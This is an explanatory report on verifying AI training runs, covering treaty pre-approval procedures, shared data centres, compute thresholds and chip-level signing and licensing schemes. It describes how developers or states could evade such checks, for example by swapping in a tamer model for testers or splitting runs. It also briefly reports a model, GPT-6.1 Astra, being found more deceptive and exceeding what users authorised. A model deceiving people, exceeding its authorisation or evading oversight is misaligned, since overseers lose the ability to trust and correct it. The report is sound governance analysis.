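# Pre-Approval of Training Runs and Shared Data Centres as Ways to Verify AI Training

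## What a verifier needs to know about a training run

Verification of AI training means checking what a developer has trained, and how, with evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. A government might want such checks to enforce its own laws on companies. Two rival states might want them before either accepts limits on AI, since a state that holds back while its rival secretly continues may only weaken itself. Writers on the subject borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the developer, data-centre operator or state whose training is under examination, and the verifier is the regulator, rival state or international body that checks the prover's claims. Under some agreements, each state is both prover and verifier (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025).

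Two arrangements would build the verifier's checks into the training infrastructure: approval of a run before it starts, and a data centre that both sides control. Both are designs, although some of their parts exist as prototypes or commercial products. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of verification methods needed years of research before anyone could use them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues were hopeful about what states could eventually achieve, but expected cheats to get round the hardware-based methods until research had made substantial progress.

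### How a training run works

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. The developer's training code takes a batch of text from a dataset, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from those before it. It then measures how wrong the predictions were and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. According to Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring large training runs, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, such a run repeats this step thousands or millions of times on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months. Developers call this phase pre-training. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the code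 shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights and the optimizer's state, the running values that the training code needs to resume from that point. Developers keep checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A verifier can test each checkpoint as a partly trained model, and can use a series of them, with the data and code that lead from one to the next, to repeat parts of the run.

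The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them one arithmetic operation on a chip. For pre-training, a rule of thumb ties the total to the size of the model and the amount of text:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

About two of the six operations go into the prediction, and about four into working out how each weight should change. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate its attempts, which takes additional operations that the rule leaves out.

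Take an invented run of 1e25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) that trains a model of 200 billion parameters on 10,000 chips. Suppose each chip does 4e14 useful operations a second, which is well below the peak of a modern AI chip, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Then:

- 10,000 × 4e14 = 4e18 FLOP a second for all the chips together
- 1e25 ÷ 4e18 = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
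- 1e25 ÷ (6 × 200 billion) = about 8.3 trillion tokens

A run of this size was at the frontier in 2024, but no longer is. That year, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the training of the most powerful systems at about 1e25 FLOP. Training compute has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The research group Epoch AI has put the largest runs at about 5e26 FLOP, fifty times the example, which would take the example's 10,000 chips four years. Some proposals would still forbid the example run. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a draft treaty clause, would ban any training run above 1e24 FLOP.

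### Why permitted and forbidden runs look alike

Suppose two developers each do the example run. One trains a model on ordinary text and code. The other adds material on breaking into computer systems, then uses reinforcement learning to reward successful attacks. Both use 10,000 chips for 29 days and draw about the same power. An inspector who counted the racks and read the electricity meter could estimate the size of each run but would learn almost nothing about its purpose.

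Shavit argues that harmful and beneficial training need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He compares the problem with uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how they are configured and how long they run. Training runs are harder to inspect in one respect. A nuclear inspector can take a sample of the uranium, but the closest equivalent for a training run is the model file, which the prover most wants to protect.

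Governments that cannot tell the two kinds of run apart tend to restrict both. Shavit's example is the American export controls of October 2022, which denied China high-performance chips regardless of each buyer's intentions, partly out of concern that buyers might use them for weapons or human rights abuses. More detailed outside measurements may help somewhat, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power readings could reliably distinguish between kinds of workload when a state is trying to disguise them.

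### The claims to be checked

The simplest claim about a training run is that it used no more than a stated number of FLOP. A verifier can set a ceiling on this number from physical facts, because 10,000 chips can do only a limited amount of computation in a week. The amount of computation has also been a fair but crude indicator of capability. It is crude because better algorithms get more capability from the same FLOP, and Harack and colleagues work on the assumption that such progress may be rapid.

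A verifier may also want to know what data and training methods a run used. Shavit's examples are whether a text dataset contains code for exploiting security flaws, and what fraction of the training steps used reinforcement learning. Such rules are easier to check for most of a run than for all of it. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule on 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but they do not claim this for a rule on 100 per cent, since a prover could break the stricter rule with very little computing. In the example run, even one per cent of the data is 83 billion tokens.

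A verifier also needs to know what the finished model can do. A rule might set a maximum score on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a user to make a biological weapon, and the tests might include extra training on the task to bring out abilities that the model does not show at first. Scher and Thiergart give three conditions for accepting a result: the verifier has tested the right model, the process was secure for both sides, and the tests measure what they are supposed to measure. Meeting the last condition is a scientific problem that secure hardware cannot solve. Methods for reading a model's inner workings might one day replace some of this testing, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers them inadequate at present for proving anything to another party.

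Rules can combine these properties. Shavit suggests one under which a model that has received more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code must score below a certain threshold on a chosen test. Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways a declared run can break any such rule. The declaration may be false, or the developer may accurately declare a forbidden run and hope that nobody notices. The verifier therefore has to establish both that the run took place as described and that the rules allow such a run.

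All this concerns runs that the prover has declared. Inspecting one run cannot establish the remaining claim, that the prover trained nothing else. The example's 10,000 chips could carry out twelve runs of the same size in a year, so even a flawless account of one run leaves eleven months of chip time unexplained, as well as any chips the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues point out that a scheme of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because a prover who means to cheat will pick the route with the least risk of discovery.

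### Declarations, and what each side must keep secret

Most existing rules rely on developers to report on themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that such reports do not replace outside verification. Rivals in particular cannot rely on them, because a false declaration is easy to write and looks exactly like an honest one. Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rule if it can still appear to comply. Scher and Thiergart add that developers have a motive to do so, because whoever builds a more capable system gets most of the gains, while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe.

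The verifier also can't rely on testing the products that a developer offers to the public, for several reasons given by Baker and colleagues. Testing public products gives no information about models that the developer uses only in-house. A dishonest developer might recognise the tester's questions and answer them with a tamer model. And a model's behaviour alone may not show how it was trained, for instance whether someone has trained its safeguards away.

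With full access to the weights, code and data, a verifier could answer most questions about a declared run, but the prover will not grant it. At two bytes each, the example run's 200 billion weights take up 400 gigabytes, which fit on a portable drive. Anyone who copied them would have the product of 29 days of training on 10,000 chips without doing the training. The training code and data reveal methods a competitor could use to build the next model.

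The verifier also has secrets, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons for keeping test content from the prover. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who has read the questions can "teach to the test", producing a model that passes but defeats the test's purpose.

Both the prover and the verifier have secrets to protect, and a human inspector would remember what they saw, so much of the literature proposes using software instead. The verifier supplies evaluation code, a program that tests a model or checks a property of its training and reports a result. Both sides may read the program beforehand. The prover's files and the verifier's questions then go into hardware that shows neither party the other's input, and only the result comes out. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping that result very small, ideally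 a bare pass or fail, so that the verifier cannot use the test to extract anything valuable. The prover will want to see more of the test to trust it, but seeing more makes the test easier to cheat.

Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic have tested an exchange of this sort. They showed that organisations could inspect a program together and run it on data that each kept private. The trial used confidential computing, a chip feature that shields data during a computation and can confirm which code ran. It concerned safety evaluations, which cover only one of the claims above.

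### Two kinds of adversary

How much proof a verifier needs depends on who might be cheating. A government can demand records from a company under its jurisdiction, fine it and prosecute its managers. The company also has to make money, which limits what it will spend on deception. An imperfect check can still deter such a company, provided that the chance of discovery and the penalty together outweigh the gain from cheating.

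A state has no such authority above it. Scher and Thiergart imagine the United States and China checking each other. In their scenario, each government spends billions of dollars on AI projects, perhaps spends billions more on defeating the checks, and has physical access to the chips. They warn against reasoning from what companies do today, because a company may avoid a wasteful method just to save money, while a state can afford it. They aim to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. A hundredfold increase would lengthen the example run from 29 days to about eight years.

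The same technology can therefore be adequate in one setting and useless in the other. Harack thinks today's confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not trust it to withstand a determined effort by a great power. Experts disagree widely about what it would take to do better. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that the most optimistic estimate for building checks into AI hardware that states could rely on against each other was two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic view was that it is impossible.

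### Pre-approval and shared data centres

Pre-approval, or "greenlighting", means that a training run may start only after the verifier has accepted its declared plan, usually with conditions. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require inspectors to give written approval before any run above a set size begins. Pre-approval lets the two sides settle their dispute about a run before the prover uses a month of chip time on it and before a dangerous model exists that someone could steal. But the verifier still needs evidence that the prover then trained what the plan describes.

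Either of two kinds of shared data centre could supply that evidence. The first is a shared training site, a jointly controlled data centre where the training run itself takes place. A site for the example run would have to hold all 10,000 chips. A recent proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, comes close to this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would each move nearly all their AI chips into "white sites", national data centres whose activities the other government could audit.

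A shared verification cluster is much smaller, and the training happens in the prover's own buildings. The prover keeps records of the run and hands over commitments, which are cryptographic fingerprints that make any later change to a file detectable. Both sides then use the cluster, which they both trust, to re-run samples of the training and test the results. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists this among the ways to check known data centres, and MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches a design that draws the samples at random. Repeating one per cent of the example run would take 100 chips the same 29 days. The prover would expose far less of its work than at a shared training site, but the verifier would have to check that the records cover everything the prover's chips did.

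## Approval before a training run starts

Pre-approval is so far only a proposal. No published EU or US rule in force in December 2026 requires a regulator's consent before a training run starts. The most detailed proposal is Article IV of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025.

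### The procedure in Article IV

The draft allows developers to train with less than 1e22 FLOP without telling anybody. For runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run beforehand and wait for written approval. Runs above 1e24 FLOP are banned. Post-training, which here mainly means further training of models that existed before the agreement, has a lower ceiling of 1e23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 1e24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public.

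Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower threshold of 1e22 FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 1e24. The example run's 10,000 chips would pass the lower threshold after 42 minutes and the ceiling in just under three days.

The report goes to the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. It must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the inspectorate can ask for more documents. Its staff may read the material at the training site or through a secure channel it has approved. The developer's side supervises them, logs what they open and prevents copying. If they do not get enough access to the data, the inspectorate can refuse the run for that reason alone.

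Inspectors representing the United States and China then decide, on site and in writing, whether to approve the run. Either country's inspectors can withhold approval or demand changes. All inspectors must check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist that the inspectorate maintains, and they may not take storage devices or data from the site. The whitelist exists because a run within the size limit could still use a new, more efficient algorithm. The MIRI draft restricts research into such algorithms, so an unlisted technique in a filing would also be evidence of forbidden research.

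Once a run has started, the inspectorate may monitor it, and the developer must hand over checkpoints on request, including the final model. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the inspectorate can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. The draft sets no limit on the length of a pause and leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that is not yet written. A government that discovers an unreported run above the threshold must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the inspectorate's approval.

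The inspectorate can make exceptions for activities that its director considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. An exception can allow a run above the ceiling under supervision, or make approval the default for a smaller run. The United States and China can each veto any exception.

The MIRI draft sets no deadline for the inspectors. Under a different Article IV, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, a run counts as approved if the reviewing agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency may extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice, though governments can appeal against excessive delays. It also keeps information about a declared run to itself unless it finds a violation, whereas the inspectorate in the MIRI draft passes such information to the United States and China so that each can make its own checks.

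### Approval by a national regulator

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a version that a single country could introduce in steps. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, which independent assessors could review. Eventually they would need the regulator's approval to start, as is already required for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The regulator would refuse approval if a company could not show that the risks were low enough. It would decide again before release, when it could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Governments could enforce these rules by denying uncooperative companies access to large concentrations of advanced chips.

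Belfield has a much higher threshold in mind. He takes 1e26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expects it to rise, so that the rules affect only the few largest runs. The example run is ten times Article IV's limit but only a tenth of Belfield's threshold. The thresholds differ because MIRI's team wants to halt the advance of general AI capabilities, while Belfield wants to supervise it.

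The central document in Belfield's filing could be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to write them. A safety case starts from a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the example run, the main claim might be that no checkpoint will give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer could support it with test results from earlier models of similar size, proof that it had removed certain papers from the dataset, and a commitment to stop if a checkpoint scored above a set level. The reviewer would look for weaknesses in the argument, for instance that the earlier models had received much less reinforcement learning.

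The definition refers to deploying a system, and before training there is no system to examine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a legal analysis of AI licensing, nevertheless describes it as an advantage of approval rules that developers would have to make the case for release before development begins. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal international agreement might rest on approved safety cases. They use compute thresholds instead because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to specify what a good case would contain.

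### Filing the example run

Suppose the example run has received a carve-out, or that negotiators have agreed on a higher ceiling. Combining Article IV's list with Belfield's, the developer would file:

- the size of the run, 1e25 FLOP, with a separate figure for any reinforcement learning
- the site, the 10,000 chips and the planned 29 days
- the complete training code, with the techniques it uses marked against the whitelist
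- the dataset, open to inspection under supervision
- the capabilities and risks that the developer expects, and the evidence for them
- the protection of the weights against theft
- the tests planned during and after training
- the changes that the developer wants to be free to make along the way

Inspectors could check the first two items with a calculator and a visit. They could not read the whole dataset, which holds roughly six trillion words and would take one person more than 45,000 years at 250 words a minute without sleep. They would have to search it with software or draw documents at random. If one document in 10,000 broke the rules, a random sample of 30,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that did, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 0.05. Forbidden material ten times rarer would need a sample ten times larger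 for the same chance. Inspectors would also have to recognise the offending document, which may be difficult with, say, an obscure paper on virology.

### Changes during the run

Developers adjust long runs as they go. Article IV deals with this by having the inspectorate approve a set of small modifications in advance, which the developer then reports as it makes them. It gives no examples. For the example run, the division might look like this:

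| Change | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the last checkpoint after a chip fails | Log entry | The code, data and plan stay the same |
| Lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step shifts the weights | Report, within an agreed range | Routine response to unstable training |
| Raise the share of code in the data from 20 to 25 per cent | Report, within an agreed range | Inspectors have already had access to the data |
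| Add a new dataset | Fresh consent | No inspector has seen it |
| Train for ten more days | Fresh consent | Adds about 3.5e24 FLOP |
| Add a stage of reinforcement learning, or change what it rewards | Fresh consent | May give the model new abilities |
| Switch to a technique that is not on the whitelist | Refusal, unless the whitelist changes | Article IV forbids it |

Even entries that look harmless, such as restarts after a failure, need limits. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, it will have to repeat half an hour of work on average after each failure, or 7e21 FLOP. Fifty failures would add 3.6 per cent to the run's total compute, so the filing should include a margin for repeated steps. The developer could also use a restart to load different code or weights, and the inspectors would need some technical means of confirming that it had not done so.

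The data mix is the hardest part of the plan to settle in advance. Switching five per cent of the example run's tokens from web pages to code changes 415 billion tokens, and the effect depends on what the code does. An inspectorate would probably allow wide ranges for ordinary material and very narrow ones for subjects such as virology or software exploits. It would also want to cap the total change, since a developer could otherwise depart substantially from the approved plan through a series of small permitted changes.

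### What existing laws and pledges require

Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act require a developer that offers general-purpose models in the EU to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 1e25 FLOP. The developer must do so within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it, but does not have to wait for a reply. The example run uses exactly 1e25 FLOP, so a single restart would put it over the threshold.

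American state laws do not require developers to get consent or give notice before a training run. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills. OpenAI's compliance document for the California and EU laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

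President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 1e26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The Trump administration has instead built a framework for evaluating advanced models before their public release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described it as voluntary but noted doubts about whether it really was. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling it a "de facto" licensing system, although the administration had not published the text and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Even if the framework amounts to licensing, it governs release, so a company may train a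 model before it is evaluated.

The White House accord of September 2026 does not require companies to get approval or give notice before a training run. Six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) agreed to controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could still punish companies that break such public promises.

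Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the evaluators would have the same access as employees. They could check whether staff follow safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training. They could see far more of a run than the European Commission learns from a notification, but the pledge, as reported, gives them no power to stop one.

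OpenAI has come closest to pre-approval, but the approval comes from within the company. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models, including live monitoring that can automatically pause a run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star", as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported, and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process already introduced and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI does not have to notify any outside body.

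At the end of November, OpenAI proposed extending the idea to the whole industry, with developers showing that their safeguards were sufficient before they built more powerful systems. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal left open how anyone would enforce this and what part governments would play. Amodei had asked in June for a federal agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, but he modelled it on aircraft inspections, which take place before the product ships. The new Congress could conceivably pass a law closer to pre-approval. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that legislators could make companies secure their model weights against theft before they train more powerful models. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs, but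 that a presidential veto would be much harder to overcome.

### Delay

At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the example run's 10,000 chips cost $600,000 a day. Leaving them idle through a 30-day review would cost the developer $18 million, slightly more than the run itself. A developer can avoid most of this cost by applying for approval while the chips are doing other work. It has less room to plan when it needs new approval halfway through a run.

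Belfield answers that frontier runs are rare and slow to prepare. Only a few companies can carry them out, once or twice a year, and they already assess the risks when planning them, so sharing the assessment adds little. This argument is convincing at 1e26 FLOP but not at Article IV's threshold. The example's 10,000 chips could carry out more than 12,000 runs of 1e22 FLOP in a year, and developers do make many small experimental runs. Inspectors from two countries could not sign for each run in person.

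Software might review the routine cases. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance and suggests automating the review, which could make it much faster than review by the ethics boards and drug regulators that now approve medical research. Nobody has shown that automated review would work against a developer who writes the filing to get past it. According to the paper, registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also leave deliberate violators without an excuse, since they would have to evade registration altogether.

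Recent events suggest that developers can live with delays of this length. Anthropic delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. Both companies chose to do so, which is easier than having to wait for someone else's approval. OpenAI has complained of the competitive disadvantage and, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), gives it as a reason for common standards. A review that delayed every developer equally would remove much of that disadvantage.

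### Judging a model that does not exist yet

MIRI's team would rather limit capabilities than FLOP, but concedes that nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do. Developers have the same difficulty with their own models. OpenAI had the code, the data and the previous model when it trained GPT-6.1 Astra. But according to press reports quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, its staff found in internal tests that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. The company cancelled the release. An inspector who had seen only the training plan would probably not have predicted these problems either.

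Article IV avoids some of this difficulty by relying on experience instead of prediction. It allows only known techniques at sizes that have so far produced harmless models. That experience goes out of date, however. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the 1e24 FLOP ceiling two years from now would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 9e24 FLOP today, which is almost the size of the example run. The inspectorate's director can lower the thresholds at once when inaction would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China agree to it.

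OpenAI would base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity reflects capability more closely than FLOP does, but a developer can measure it only after there is a model to test. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

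The better reply is to have the initial approval certify less. It can mean only that the plan breaks no known rule and that the developer has adequate security. The reviewer can then make continuation depend on tests of the run's checkpoints, and pause the run if the results are bad. This is a weaker assurance than the word "approval" suggests, and it depends on the tests being good and on someone being willing to stop a run that has already cost millions.

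### Trade secrets

Article IV would give foreign inspectors access to almost everything a developer wants to hide. They may read all the code and data, and the inspectorate can request any checkpoint, including the finished model. The ban on removing storage devices protects the dataset, which is too large to memorise, but it does little to protect the methods. An engineer who has seen an unusual learning-rate schedule or a clever way of filtering data can remember it and describe it to others. The MIRI draft acknowledges that verification may leak sensitive information, and accepts this in order to avoid what MIRI regards as a risk of extinction. A government that thinks the risk is lower has less reason to accept the same trade-off.

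The draft allows review through "secure mechanisms", which could be less intrusive. Evaluation code could search the dataset or compare the training code with the whitelist and report only the result, if both sides trusted the hardware it ran on. Belfield's filing also reveals less, because a safety case can describe the data without handing it over. But the regulator then has to rely more on the developer's description, which may be tolerable for a national regulator but not for a rival state.

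### Who controls the approver

Established companies have an interest in shaping the rules and know more about the subject than most regulators. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. If a regulator adopted its standards as the test for approval, three incumbents would have written the rules for their new competitors. This risk is especially high with a whitelist, because a start-up with a new training method would have to get the list changed before it could make a run of any size. Amodei notes that Anthropic's support for regulation has already drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator.

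The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but according to an article in Lawfare, start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden. A compute threshold suits pre-approval better, because a company that cannot afford a frontier run never has to file. The threshold does not help a well-funded newcomer, for whom the choice of reviewers matters more. Under the White House commitments, companies choose their own auditors, who do not need a government licence. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is sceptical of new regulation, asks who would set the criteria under a similar proposal and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

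Letting governments decide creates the opposite danger, that they will refuse runs for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on one leading AI company with "little to no justification", according to *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A senior official said the administration would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". The commentary warns that a future administration could use the same discretion against models whose opinions it dislikes. A power to refuse training runs would be stronger than export controls, because it would take effect before the public knew a model was planned.

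The administration did this without any licensing law, however, and the commentary complains that no statute limits what it can do. A well-drafted approval law could restrict the grounds for refusal, set a deadline, require published reasons, and allow appeals to a court. Article IV does none of this. Either country's inspectors may withhold approval without giving a reason, so each government could block the other's medical or commercial models in a trade dispute. The only restraint is that the other side can do the same. Fixed grounds for refusal would limit this abuse, but they would also oblige inspectors to approve a run that worried them if their reason was not on the list.

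## Making the hardware run only the approved code

After an inspector approves a training plan, the developer could still run different code. Several proposals would therefore have the chips, or devices attached to them, check that the code matches what was approved. Confidential computing is the only one of the technologies involved that developers can already buy, and the others are designs.

The check relies on two standard tools of cryptography. A hash is the kind of fingerprint used in commitments, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The verifier signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can confirm the signature with the matching public key. For the example run, the procedure would be:

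1. The developer freezes the training code, the settings and a list of the data files with their hashes, and computes one hash of the whole package.
2. The verifier confirms that it has reviewed this package. It signs the hash together with any conditions, such as the identities of the 10,000 chips, a ceiling on FLOP and an expiry date. Under a treaty, inspectors from both states would sign.
3. Each chip, or a device beside it, recomputes the hash of the package it is about to load and checks the signature with the verifier's public key.
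4. If both match, the run starts. If either does not, the chip refuses to work.

The hashing takes little time. At four bytes a token, the example run's data take up about 33 terabytes. If each processor core hashes a gigabyte a second, 100 cores could hash all of it in under six minutes.

Chips already check their own firmware, the low-level code that operates them, in this way. Nvidia's H100 will not start with firmware that lacks a valid signature, according to product documentation quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024). Training code is harder to control because developers change it far more often, and even a slightly lower learning rate would produce a new hash. To allow small adjustments, the package would need to include a program that accepts a new learning rate only within the range inspectors had approved. For restarts,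 the chips would need to hash each checkpoint as they save it and later resume only from a checkpoint with a matching hash.

### A signature for every job

The strictest scheme is workload approval. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the verifier approves each job in advance, and the chips work only when they receive a valid signature. This would prove that the code that started was the code the verifier had approved. The code's hash reveals nothing about the code, but the verifier has to know what it is signing, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could know this without substantial access to the developer's algorithms.

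Today's AI chips check signatures on firmware, but not on the programs that customers run. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that workload approval would take two to five years to design and introduce, and warned that existing hardware might never enforce it reliably. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the engineering of 20 such mechanisms and found no prototype in which several parties jointly sign off a training run.

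Once a job had started, it would run at full speed, but developers would have to wait for signatures on their many small experiments. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest two exemptions, one for a class of irrevocably allowed workloads and one for clusters below a size limit. The second exemption would need a way to keep count across jobs, because a developer could split one large run into many small ones.

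### Licences that run out

Offline licensing limits how much a chip may work but leaves the owner free to choose the code. In Petrie's design, the regulator signs a small licence file that identifies one chip, has a licence number and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. When the chip starts up, it checks for a licence that identifies that chip and has a valid signature and a higher number than any it has used before. It records the number so that nobody can use the licence twice, and counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it finds another valid licence. The owner can carry the file to the chip on a drive, so the chip needs no internet connection.

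Petrie's example licence grants 1e15 cycles, which lasts just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. The example run would need five licences per chip, or 50,000 in all. A verifier that issued them weekly could end the run within a week by withholding the next batch. An owner might try to stockpile licences to keep running after that, so Petrie proposes that the verifier require signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones.

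A licence proves only that a chip has done no more than a certain amount of work. The verifier learns which chips the owner has and roughly how heavily they are used. It can learn more by attaching conditions to renewal, such as requiring a checkpoint to pass a test first, which would suit approval that depends on results during the run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which the licence counts operations or memory transfers, and a chip may continue at reduced capacity after its licence runs out. Counting operations would match a FLOP ceiling better than counting cycles.

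Licensing requires less of the hardware than any of the other schemes. The H100 appears to have the features it needs, and in 2024 Petrie guessed that a proof of concept in firmware would take three months and a more robust version six months. Licensing should barely slow the chip, which checks one signature a week and keeps a counter. Power interruptions could be a bigger problem, because in this design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence.

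Scher and Thiergart estimate that firmware licences would take one to three years and consider them very unlikely to withstand attack by a state, though security cameras around the chips might help. Building the licence check into new chips would be sturdier. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 tiny checking circuits spread across the chip, which would take up less than one per cent of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of these circuits, but they would be exposed, with no sealed boundary around them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing licensing now, alongside more ambitious hardware, because licensing could reduce risks sooner.

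### Lists of permitted operations

An allow list restricts a chip to operations that an authority has certified. Article IV's whitelist gives inspectors a list of techniques to look for in the code, whereas the chip itself would enforce an allow list. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the authority issues the exact low-level code for running Llama 70B on one specific type of server. Without seeing any of the data, the verifier would know which operations the chip could perform.

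Restricting hardware to approved code suits finished models, which repeat the same operations billions of times. Training is less regular. Developers rewrite low-level code to make it faster, and the authority would have to certify every rewrite. Developers would have to train with older, slower code until it did. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an allow list would take two to five years and that the restriction would be hard to enforce on existing chips.

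Blocking a list of forbidden operations looks even harder. The obvious operation to forbid is backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change, because every ordinary training run needs it. But its arithmetic closely resembles the arithmetic of running the model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing a way to block it would take 2 to 15 years, and say that it may be impossible.

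### Sealed areas that report what they run

OpenMined's trial used confidential computing, which relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the data centre's operator cannot read or alter. Nvidia offers this feature on the H100 and its successors.

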